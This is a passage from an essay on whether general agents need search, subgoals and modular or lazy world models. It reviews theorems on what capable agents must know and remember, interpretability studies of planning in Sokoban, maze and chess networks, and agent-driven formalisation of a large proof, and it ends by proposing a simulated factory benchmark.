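Good examples are often harder to get outside chess. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published test results in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, where a computer can check the result. For example, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. This is roughly what we would expect from learning if Daniel C's argument is right. But it is not clear that search would do better, because it also needs a way to tell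 good plans from bad ones.

The argument about using everything in the world model is easier to defend. Suppose the wedding guest hears on Friday that the airport trains are on strike. A planner can add this fact to its world model and look for another route. A learned policy will respond well only if its training covered strikes or something similar enough. The robot experiments showed the same pattern in Push-T, where an imitating policy and a planner both reached a familiar goal every time, but the planner did far better when the goal varied.

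This advantage depends on the model's accuracy. Nam and colleagues' planners failed at an easy task because their models had learned from recordings of agents that always behaved in much the same way. Search therefore also needs data, though of a different kind. The recordings have to show what many different actions do, whether or not those actions are good.

The argument about computation has held up less well. Ruoss and colleagues' network has 16 layers, so it does the same 16 stages of computation for an obvious move as for one that requires looking many moves ahead. This limits what such a network can solve, although for problems of any fixed size, a large enough network could in principle store all the answers. But the leading language models of 2026 write out reasoning before they answer. Each word takes at least one more pass through the network, and they can write more when a problem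 is harder. They can also try an approach and backtrack if it fails, which is a form of search. Daniel C was right that hard problems need open-ended computation, but a learned policy can provide it by writing out its reasoning, without a separate search component.

### What a general agent must have learned

Even if learning could replace search entirely, the agent would still need to know how its world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved this for agents that reliably achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out an approximate model of its environment.

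The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can always see the current state and get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as taking a certain action or eventually reaching a certain state, and it may offer a choice between several sequences. The number n is called the depth of the goal. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, so a perfect agent has a δ of 0.

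The proof uses goals that work like bets, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a simple version. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to find this number by watching the robot. The observer tells the robot to press a blue or a red button and then push the door ten times. The robot achieves the goal if it presses blue and the door opens at most k times, or if it presses red and the door opens more than k times.

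When k is 6, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, so a competent robot presses red. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so it presses blue. The observer tries every k from 0 to 10 and sees the robot press red seven times. Subtracting a half and dividing by the number of pushes gives an estimate of 6.5/10, or 0.65. With 100 pushes per goal, the robot would switch between 69 and 70, and the estimate would be 0.695. An imperfect robot may switch in slightly the wrong place, but if it switched far from the right place, it would lose too many bets it could have won.

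Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect on goals of depth 51, the error is at most 0.1. The same bound holds at depth 501 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model, if it does this well on long enough goals. The bound is weak for rare events, though. If P is 0.001, a perfect agent's error at depth 51 could be about 0.006, or six times P.

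An agent doesn't need a world model if it cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can make the best possible choices without its choices containing any information about how likely each outcome is.

They also tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) tried a related method on a simulated two-jointed arm. The arm had learned to reach only four targets, by trial and error and without a world model of its own. A policy trained inside the recovered model did almost as well as possible on three tasks, and agents that performed better tended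 to contain more accurate models.

### A model without guaranteed parts

The observer recovers a table with one number for each combination of state, action and next state. Like the numbered table of the rocket's 36 states, it can be perfectly accurate without showing which parts of the world are independent. The agent would make the same choices whether it stored this information in separable parts or all mixed together.

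The theorem doesn't show that agents need to set subgoals either. The goals in the proof consist of subgoals, but the observer supplies them. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan. A learned policy that never compares alternatives could meet the theorem's conditions.

Some of the knowledge that a modular model would normally contain is provably unnecessary for these goals. If two lights always come on in the same step, an agent can predict both perfectly, and achieve any goal that involves them, without knowing whether the first triggers the second or the reverse. It would need that knowledge if someone removed one of the lights, but that would change the environment rather than the goal. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals. An agent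 therefore has a better reason to learn separate causes if its environment changes than if only its goals do.

### Partial models

The original theorem also assumes more competence than any agent could have in a very large world. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that choose their actions from the current state and goal alone. They proved that if such an agent is less than perfect, then for any margin, some sufficiently long goal will make it fail by at least that much. Small weaknesses can build up over a long task. For example, an agent that does 1% worse than the best possible agent at a step it must repeat 300 times will succeed only about 5% as often.

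Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on the chance of getting from s to s′ with action a, its choices give a good estimate of that chance, whatever it believes about the rest of the world. At depth 51, the estimate's error for a perfect agent is at most about 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the earlier theorem. However, certifying a transition this way requires knowing its true probability beforehand, so the method can check an agent's knowledge but can't replace a missing model of the environment.

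This suits many real tasks, where success depends on a few steps. An agent that buys things online has to know what the login and checkout buttons do, but it can be completely wrong about most of the other links on the page.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for actions that an agent can carry out in a given state. A robot can pick up a block beside its hand but not one across the room, so it needs an accurate model only of picking up the nearby block. They also calculated how much search this saves. If there are 100 coarse actions, only 5 are worth considering, and the task needs one particular sequence of 6, random search would take an average of 100^6, or a trillion, attempts with all 100 actions and 5^6 = 15,625 with only the 5.

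But if the short list lacks a necessary action, the search will never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues solve this by occasionally trying unlisted actions and adjusting how often. For a sequence of length L, the expected number of attempts is at most e(2L + 3) times the number needed with the best fixed rate of trying unlisted actions. In the example, this factor is about 41, so the expected number of attempts is at most 640,000, far fewer than a trillion.

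One experiment compared two versions of a search that used a language model to predict what would happen to blocks on a simulated table. The full version considered every action. In the partial version, the language model first listed the actions that were possible in the current state, and the search considered only those. With three blocks and a limit of four simulations per search, the full version never found a rewarding state, while the partial version needed 2.75 simulations on average to find one. The partial version also did better with five and seven blocks, but each test was run only four times. In a separate test with a perfect simulator, planning failed badly when the lists of possible actions were wrong.

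These studies support modelling only part of the world, which is a weaker property than lazy modelling because an agent could learn a partial model in advance and never add to it. The language model in the block experiment does make its predictions on demand, but what it predicts depends mainly on what the robot can do and little on what the current plan needs.

### Memory and modularity

Agents usually can't see everything that matters, so they also have to remember. Nayebi proved that an agent must remember any difference between two pasts that would change its best choice, or else do worse. Suppose the wedding guest is at her front door and can't see inside her bag. If she packed her passport, she has a 90% chance of boarding her flight. If she didn't, the chance is 10%. Someone who remembers whether she packed it can bet on whether she will board and win 90% of the time in both cases.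 If both pasts are equally common, someone who can't tell them apart will win only half of the bets on average, which is 44% below the best possible result.

Nayebi's theorems require good performance only on average over a set of tests, and they cover agents that choose partly at random. Two other papers support similar conclusions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends Richens and colleagues' theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe, and shows that the theorem needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task or environment they are in. They have to infer this from experience, so any world model they have must be in their memory.

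Nayebi also derives a form of modularity from good performance. If the tests fall into separate groups, such as tests about trains and tests about presents, an agent that does well overall must remember the distinctions that matter in each group. Nayebi calls this informational modularity and describes modular decomposition as a consequence of what the tasks require.

The result is weaker than this description suggests, because the memory must contain the information for each group but need not store the groups separately. The 40 scrambled numbers from the earlier example would meet this requirement. Another of Nayebi's results shows that if two agents do well on the same tests and remember nothing unnecessary, there is a reversible translation between their memories. Such a translation can turn a neatly divided memory into an entangled one, so the two count as equivalent under the theorem.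 Proving that agents need separable parts would require a further assumption, for example about how much computation it takes to use or update a memory.

### Agents that act by writing

Language-model agents are the most general agents now in use. They write commands or code, run them, read the results and continue. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, as many actions as the robot arm had. There are therefore about 10^100 possible 20-token commands, most of them nonsense.

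The model writes a command one part at a time, without searching through these possibilities. It chooses each part based on the parts already written, having learned from an enormous amount of text and code which tokens tend to come next. This doesn't require the parts to be independent or a subgoal to narrow the choice. It is another way to handle a high-dimensional action space, besides planning joints separately or giving a learned skill a simple target. It works because people have already written so many examples of sensible commands, which meets the condition Daniel C set for learning.

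Task length is a separate difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. It doesn't measure the number of steps. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated the results with tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in the original results, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

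An agent that finishes a long programming task must pass through many intermediate states, but this doesn't show that it chose them as subgoals. If it writes a plan or a list of tasks and works through it, that is evidence that it did. A missing plan is harder to interpret. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They might be dividing these problems into parts internally, or they might have learned more direct ways to solve them, and an observer can't tell which from the answer alone.

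### Dividing up a 15,000-page proof

Decomposition is much easier to see when many agents share a project. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, translated one of the longest proofs in mathematics into Lean. A computer can check every step of a proof written in this language. The proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written it over several decades, in more than 500 articles. The agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

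They began with a blueprint of the proof, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the system split the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Each milestone is a subgoal, and the statement of a theorem is a narrow interface between parts. An agent can use a theorem without knowing how another agent proved it, and Lean rejects any proof that relies on more than the theorem states.

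This helped when an argument published in 1986 for one of the steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, turned out to depend on a false claim. The argument was a coarse plan that nobody could refine as written. The team found another way to prove the theorem, with help from two mathematicians who had worked on the classification. The rest of the proof uses only what the theorem states, so it didn't have to change.

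Mathematics is unusually suited to this way of working. A proved theorem stays proved, so no agent can undo another's work, and a computer can check each part. A team planning a company's deliveries has neither advantage. People had also already divided much of the work by organising the original proof into theorems. The project shows that agents can make very good use of a decomposition, but it provides less evidence about whether they could find one themselves.

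FormaTheoria, a system built by researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick, does more of the goal decomposition itself. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes its work on four theorems from the same classification. The system starts from the original books and papers, works out which results depend on others, and splits large goals into smaller theorems. It keeps a map of the proof and records failed attempts there so that it doesn't repeat them.

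For one of the four theorems, the map contains 30,298 statements and 186,187 dependencies. Each statement depends directly on about six others on average, although the longest chain of dependencies has 458 levels. The amount of reading a proof will require can't be predicted, so FormaTheoria looks up missing results when the proof needs them, and it proves a result shared by several tasks only once. Its models had to compress their working information hundreds of times, which suggests that they couldn't hold the whole proof at once. The modular model is this map, which is outside the neural networks that use it.

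FormaTheoria worked 4.2 times as fast when it ran independent tasks in parallel. This shows one benefit of knowing which parts are independent. But both versions divided the proof into the same parts, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of dividing it. Measuring that would require giving the same models the same theorem and computing budget, once with a map of the proof and once without. Even then, the models without a map might write their own.

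Agents can also reuse existing parts. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a machine-checked version of a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. People and AI agents can import its definitions and theorems into new proofs. Learned world models have been much less successful at reusing parts across tasks, perhaps because nothing like Lean ensures that a part keeps the same meaning from one task to the next.

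### Strict, practical and explicit requirements

None of the theorems shows that an agent strictly needs subgoals, modularity or lazy modelling. They do show, in the settings they cover, that an agent that reliably achieves varied, long goals must have learned how the relevant parts of its world behave. If it can't see everything, it must also remember what affects its choices, but it can store all this knowledge in any form.

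In practice, the answer depends on how many good examples are available and how large the task is. With plenty of good examples, a learned policy can handle an enormous action space without setting subgoals, as language models do when they write a command. A project too large for an agent to consider all at once seems to need dividing into parts, with a reliable record of how they fit together. The agent can keep that record outside its own world model, in a blueprint or a library.

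Language-model agents often write explicit subgoals in their plans, but this doesn't show that the network itself has a separate component for subgoals or a world model that can be read part by part. A written plan is easier to inspect and edit than a network, which helps alignment researchers as long as the agent follows the plan. If models can solve hard problems without visible reasoning, they may also be able to pursue subgoals that never appear in the plan.

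## What do toy environments fail to test?

Researchers have to look inside a model's network to find a plan that the model never writes down. So far they have mostly done this with networks that play small games. Mazes are a popular choice because their structure is well understood and a network that solves them is small enough to analyze in detail, as tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues explain in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (2023). They wanted to know whether such a network searches, considering possible future steps before choosing the next one, or relies on shortcuts such as remembering patterns that recur in many mazes.

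Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a network is planning, because a good enough set of shortcuts also solves the maze. One check is to test the network on mazes of an unfamiliar size, or on mazes with loops if it has only seen mazes without them. A more direct method is to find the plan inside the network, change it, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Plans inside networks that play Sokoban

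In the game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. It had no separate world model or search procedure. Each board had 8×8 squares, four boxes and four targets.

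The researchers mainly used probes, small classifiers that each predict one fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given only the board, so they can't simply have been solving the level themselves. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

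To find out whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short way or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed. Random patterns of similar strength had the same effect in at most about a third of levels.

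*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network of this design builds its routes. Its internal state is 96 grids that match the board. In 59 of them, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move off that square in a certain direction. Learned weights extend each route one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so another route can replace it. Erasing what these 59 grids had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

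The weights that extend a route encode where each move leads, so they form part of a world model, although the network was never explicitly trained to build one. They can also be reused on a larger board. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4.

This is very good evidence that planning can develop in a network that nobody designed to plan, but weaker evidence that modularity develops by itself. The network's designers built in some of the modularity by applying the same weights at every square and storing the network's activity in a grid shaped like the board. The two papers also decode routes, which are not quite subgoals. Their closest evidence of subgoals is that some grids hold the route for a later box until an earlier box has passed through the same square.

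A planner can also spread its work over time. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a Sokoban network with fewer layers solved almost exactly as many levels as a deeper one, apparently because it kept planning while it moved. The same paper divided each layer of a Sokoban network into eight sub-networks and varied how many of the others each could read. The agent scored highest when every sub-network could read all the others, so dividing up the network didn't help, even though plans in Sokoban networks divide neatly by square and direction.

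### Maps and goals inside maze networks

Transformers have no built-in grid, so finding a map inside one is more surprising. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) showed that a probe can read which squares of a maze are connected from a small maze-solving transformer. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) then showed that such networks use this information. The two transformers in the 2024 study received each maze as a written list of connected squares in random order, and the mazes were at most 7×7 squares.

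Spies and colleagues found internal features that stood for single connections, and switched them on and off. When they switched on an extra connection, a network often planned a route through a wall. Switching a connection off worked less reliably. One of the transformers failed whenever its written list of connections was longer than any it had seen in training. But when the researchers added a connection by switching on its feature instead, that transformer used it 35% of the time. This is a modular world model in Daniel C's sense, because someone can change one connection without changing the others.

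The parts of a world model don't have to be the ones a person would choose. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. It organised information about the board by rows, columns and boxes, which the rules of Sudoku constrain, rather than cell by cell, as a human analyst would expect.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal instead of a map. Their agent had learned to reach a piece of cheese that, during training, was always in the top right 5×5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

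Partway through the network, 11 of 128 internal grids tracked the cheese. Changing one number out of 32,768 often redirected the agent, which is a small version of what alignment researchers hope to do with a retargetable search. But some places were hard to send the agent to, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 grids, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

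### Looking ahead in chess

The network in Leela, the chess program from the previous section, can choose a move in a single pass without external search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it looks ahead internally. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and copied the network's activity for one square from the changed position into its processing of the original.

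The most revealing square was the one where the player's second move would land. Copying its activity in one of the middle layers lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a 50% chance into 13%. On average, the largest effect from any unrelated square would turn 50% into about 37%. A probe could also read the player's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues had picked puzzles that seemed to need planning, and they don't claim the network looks ahead in every position.

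*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports traces of future moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, although the seventh was hard to detect. Cruz also found that the network computes alternative lines of play. When there were two good lines, disturbing the squares involved in one often made the network switch to the other. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* similarly reports that Leela's computations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel.

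A network can also find the right plan and then not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's network ranks the winning move first in a middle layer but finally chooses another. Its look-ahead worked normally, but the later layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers steered the network away from safer moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. So designers who give a new goal to a search they find inside a network can't assume that the network will act on the result.

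### Six features that a test needs

These worlds are tiny, which is what made the experiments possible. But an environment tests Daniel C's claim only if an agent without subgoals, a modular world model or lazy modelling does worse in it. That takes six features:

1. *The agent sets many action components at once.* An agent in a maze has four possible moves and can compare them all, so it has no reason to divide an action into parts.
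2. *The world has parts that the agent can act on separately.* If nothing moves except the agent, there is little for a modular model to separate. If everything affects everything else, separating the parts is no use.
3. *The state is too large for the agent to hold.* Otherwise the agent can model the whole world in advance and never has to decide which parts to work out.
4. *Most details are irrelevant to the current plan, but would matter to another.* If every detail matters, a lazy agent has to work out all of them. If some details never matter, training can teach the agent to discard them permanently, which is abstraction and not lazy modelling.
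5. *Goals change after training.* If the goal is always the same, a learned habit can replace planning, and the agent needs to know nothing about places off its usual route.
6. *No shortcut succeeds without planning.* In a maze without loops, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall will always reach the exit, with no map and no plan. Shortcuts can also come from the training data, as they did when the cheese was always in the top right.

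Subgoals also need a long horizon to be useful, but toy environments often have one.

The size of a state is different from the number of possible states. Chess has more than 10^40 possible positions, far too many to list, but each can be described by listing what is on 64 squares. A chess player therefore needs some way to limit the search but can easily keep the whole board in view.

### How real environments compare

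The table covers eight environments that researchers use. The entry for whole-body control describes the waypoint experiment from the section on learned planners, and the other entries describe a standard or typical version of each environment.

| Environment | Action at each step | Separate parts | Size of the state | Irrelevant detail | New goals | Known shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
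| Maze | 1 of 4 moves | None | 49 squares, all visible | Dead ends | Start and end vary | Following a wall |
| Sokoban | 1 of 4 moves | 4 boxes that can block each other | 64 squares, all visible | Little | Layout varies, task doesn't | Few |
| Chess | 1 of about 30 moves | Up to 32 pieces, closely linked | 64 squares, all visible | Little | No | Copying a stronger program |
| MiniGrid | 1 of 7 actions | A few keys, doors and other objects | Up to about 25×25 squares, 7×7 visible | Some | In some tasks | A fixed routine, such as key, door, exit |
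| Push-T | 2 numbers | The agent and one block | 5 numbers | None | In some tests | Imitating recordings |
| Crafter | 1 of 17 actions | Many plants, minerals and creatures | 64×64 squares, 63 visible | A lot | No, 22 fixed achievements | Routines for early achievements |
| Minecraft | About 20 keys and buttons, plus 2 mouse directions | Very many | About 10^18 blocks | Nearly everything | If the tester sets them | Imitating human players |
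| Whole-body control | 48 numbers | Closely linked joints, separate objects | Real places, seen through a camera | Nearly everything | Yes | Imitating human movement |

None of the eight clearly has all six features, but they fall short in different ways. Sokoban is much harder than a maze because each box needs its own route to a target, the order matters, and a mistake can be permanent. On boards of unlimited size, the game is PSPACE-complete. A planner that treats each box as a subgoal therefore has an advantage. But an 8×8 board with four boxes has at most about 38 million arrangements of boxes and player, and a breadth-first search that keeps track of the arrangements it has visited could examine them all on an ordinary computer. Sokoban also has only four moves, so it can't test whether subgoals help with a large action space.

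Chess has more possible moves and far more positions, and good players look many moves ahead, so it is a good test of search. But it is a poor test of lazy modelling because nothing is hidden, nearly every piece might matter, and the goal is always to win.

Crafter, a simple survival game, has a larger, partly hidden world with many details that a given plan can ignore. However, a network with millions of parameters can easily store the map's 4,096 squares, and the agent takes one simple action at a time. OneLife learned the rules of a similar game, but it didn't have to find the separate parts itself.

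Minecraft comes closest to having every feature. Its world has 10^18 blocks, more than any agent could store, and the game creates them only as a player approaches. Making a diamond pickaxe takes a skilled player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps at 20 steps per second. But people have posted so many recordings and guides online that an agent may succeed by imitating them. It is also hard to say exactly which parts of the world affect which others, and without knowing this, researchers can't check whether an agent's model is divided correctly.

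The whole-body task has the most action components, but each of its plans covers only two seconds. Even a lifelike environment can therefore leave out something the claim depends on, such as a long horizon. But Nam and colleagues exposed a serious weakness in learned world models just by changing the goal in Push-T, a simple task.

### What small worlds are good for

In a toy environment, researchers can know the right answer. Jenner and colleagues could look for the player's second move because each puzzle has a single winning line. Bush and colleagues could compare each predicted route with the route the agent then took. No one can list the right intermediate steps for running a household in the same way.

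Small experiments also take little time and hardware to repeat. Cruz ran all of his in two days on one consumer graphics card. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same planning mechanisms in four more networks that had started from different random values, so the first result was probably not due to chance.

In toy environments, researchers can also change one thing at a time. Bush and colleagues could build levels in which the main choice was between a long route and a short one, whereas two real kitchens differ in hundreds of ways. Researchers can then apply methods developed this way to larger systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a decoder to read a whole plan from a language model's internal activity before and after the model reasons in words, though the test environment is still a grid with 7 to 15 squares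 on each side.

How much a toy environment can establish depends on the result. If a network that plays Sokoban develops planning, that proves ordinary training can produce planning, even though the world is small. But if an agent solves a maze without subgoals, we learn very little about whether an agent could run a factory without them.

### Which environments select for world models?

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no world model, so an environment has to set longer goals to make one necessary. Nayebi makes the general point that an agent need not track a distinction that its tasks never test. The agent does have to track which condition it is in if its tasks come from a mixture of conditions with different best choices, such as normal days and strike days on a railway.

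*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* proves a more exact result about hidden differences. Suppose a robot works in two houses whose halls look identical. Its charger is upstairs in one house and downstairs in the other, and the robot could have noticed which house it was in on the way to the hall. If it performs well in both, its memory must usually differ between the two halls. Let D measure this difference, from 0 if the memories are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. If the robot reaches the hall at step t in both houses, then

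D ≥ 1 − 2ε / (ργ^t g)

Here ε is how far the robot's total score may fall below the best possible, ρ is the lowest probability with which a good robot reaches the hall, γ is the discount per step, and g is how much worse it is to go the wrong way. If ε is 0.05, ρ is 1, γ is 0.99, t is 10 and g is 0.5, D is at least 0.78. If the robot is equally likely to be in either house, someone who could see only its memory could identify the house correctly at least 89% of the time.

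If the houses differed only in their wallpaper, the robot could forget which was which. Adding hidden detail to an environment therefore makes an agent remember it only if the detail changes what the agent should do.

The situations an agent meets must also be too varied for any feasible store of remembered responses to cover. This is easy to arrange in a world with many separate parts, because the possible combinations multiply.

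These results concern what an agent has to know or remember. They don't show which environments would lead it to keep that knowledge in separable parts, and we would need an experiment to find out.

### A test that would separate the views

A simulated factory could provide one. Every machine has a dial with ten settings, and the agent sets all the dials at each step. What a machine does next depends on its own state, its dial and the machines linked to it. An order specifies the final state of every machine. It also uses four materials from a storeroom, which differ from order to order, and the agent has to plan around how much of each is left. The experimenters can then vary three things independently:

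- the number of dials: 8, 16 or 32
- the coupling between machines, measured by tree-width: 1, 3 or 7
- the number of materials in the storeroom: 10, 1,000 or 100,000

This gives 27 kinds of factory. Every agent should have the same number of parameters, the same amount of training data and the same computing time per decision. Otherwise a modular agent might win just because it is bigger. To keep the horizon similar, the experimenters can run the factory for 12 steps with random dial settings and use the final state as the order, so that every order is possible in at most 12 steps.

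The agents should include planners with and without subgoals, each tested with both an ordinary and a modular world model. Some should read the whole storeroom before planning, and others should look up a material only when they need it for the plan. The agents should also include a learned policy that never searches, because if it does as well as the planners on new orders, the factory probably has a shortcut.

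Three views make different predictions:

| Change | Planners need modular models and lazy modelling | Learning is enough | World models become modular by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dials, low coupling | Only planners with modular models cope | The learned policy copes, given enough examples | Ordinary models cope, and have separable parts inside |
| Higher coupling | The advantage of modular models disappears | All agents get worse at a similar rate | Separable parts become harder to find |
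| More materials | Only agents that look up materials as needed cope | The policy learns to ignore materials the order doesn't use | No clear prediction |

The most informative result would be how the benefit of a modular model depends on both the number of dials and the coupling between them. With 32 independent dials of ten settings each, a planner that considers them jointly has 10^32 possible actions at every step, while one that considers them separately has only 320 settings to check. A modular model should therefore help more as dials are added, but only when coupling is low. If it helps just as much when coupling is high, the benefit must come from something other than separating the parts.

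The test could also check Daniel C's first claim. If subgoals are enough to handle a large action space, a planner with subgoals and an ordinary model should still work with 32 dials. The arithmetic for the robot arm suggests that it won't, unless it also has a modular model or a learned skill for reaching each subgoal.

To find out whether the parts exist explicitly inside a network, experimenters would have to edit its representation of one machine, as Spies and colleagues did with single connections, and check that its predictions about unrelated machines stay the same. An ordinary network might handle 32 dials but fail this check. An explicitly modular model would then be unnecessary, even if the agent behaved as though it had one.

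Two benchmarks from 2026 do part of this. AnyGoal changes the goal while keeping the positions and actions familiar. The continual-learning benchmark from Zhou, Watson and colleagues tests whether agents can combine tasks they learned separately. But neither separately varies the number of action components, the coupling and the amount of irrelevant detail.

A weakness of the factory is that its designers decide how separable it is. The test could show how much coupling there can be before modular models stop helping a planner, but not whether kitchens, railways and companies fall below that level. Someone would have to measure the coupling in real settings to find out.
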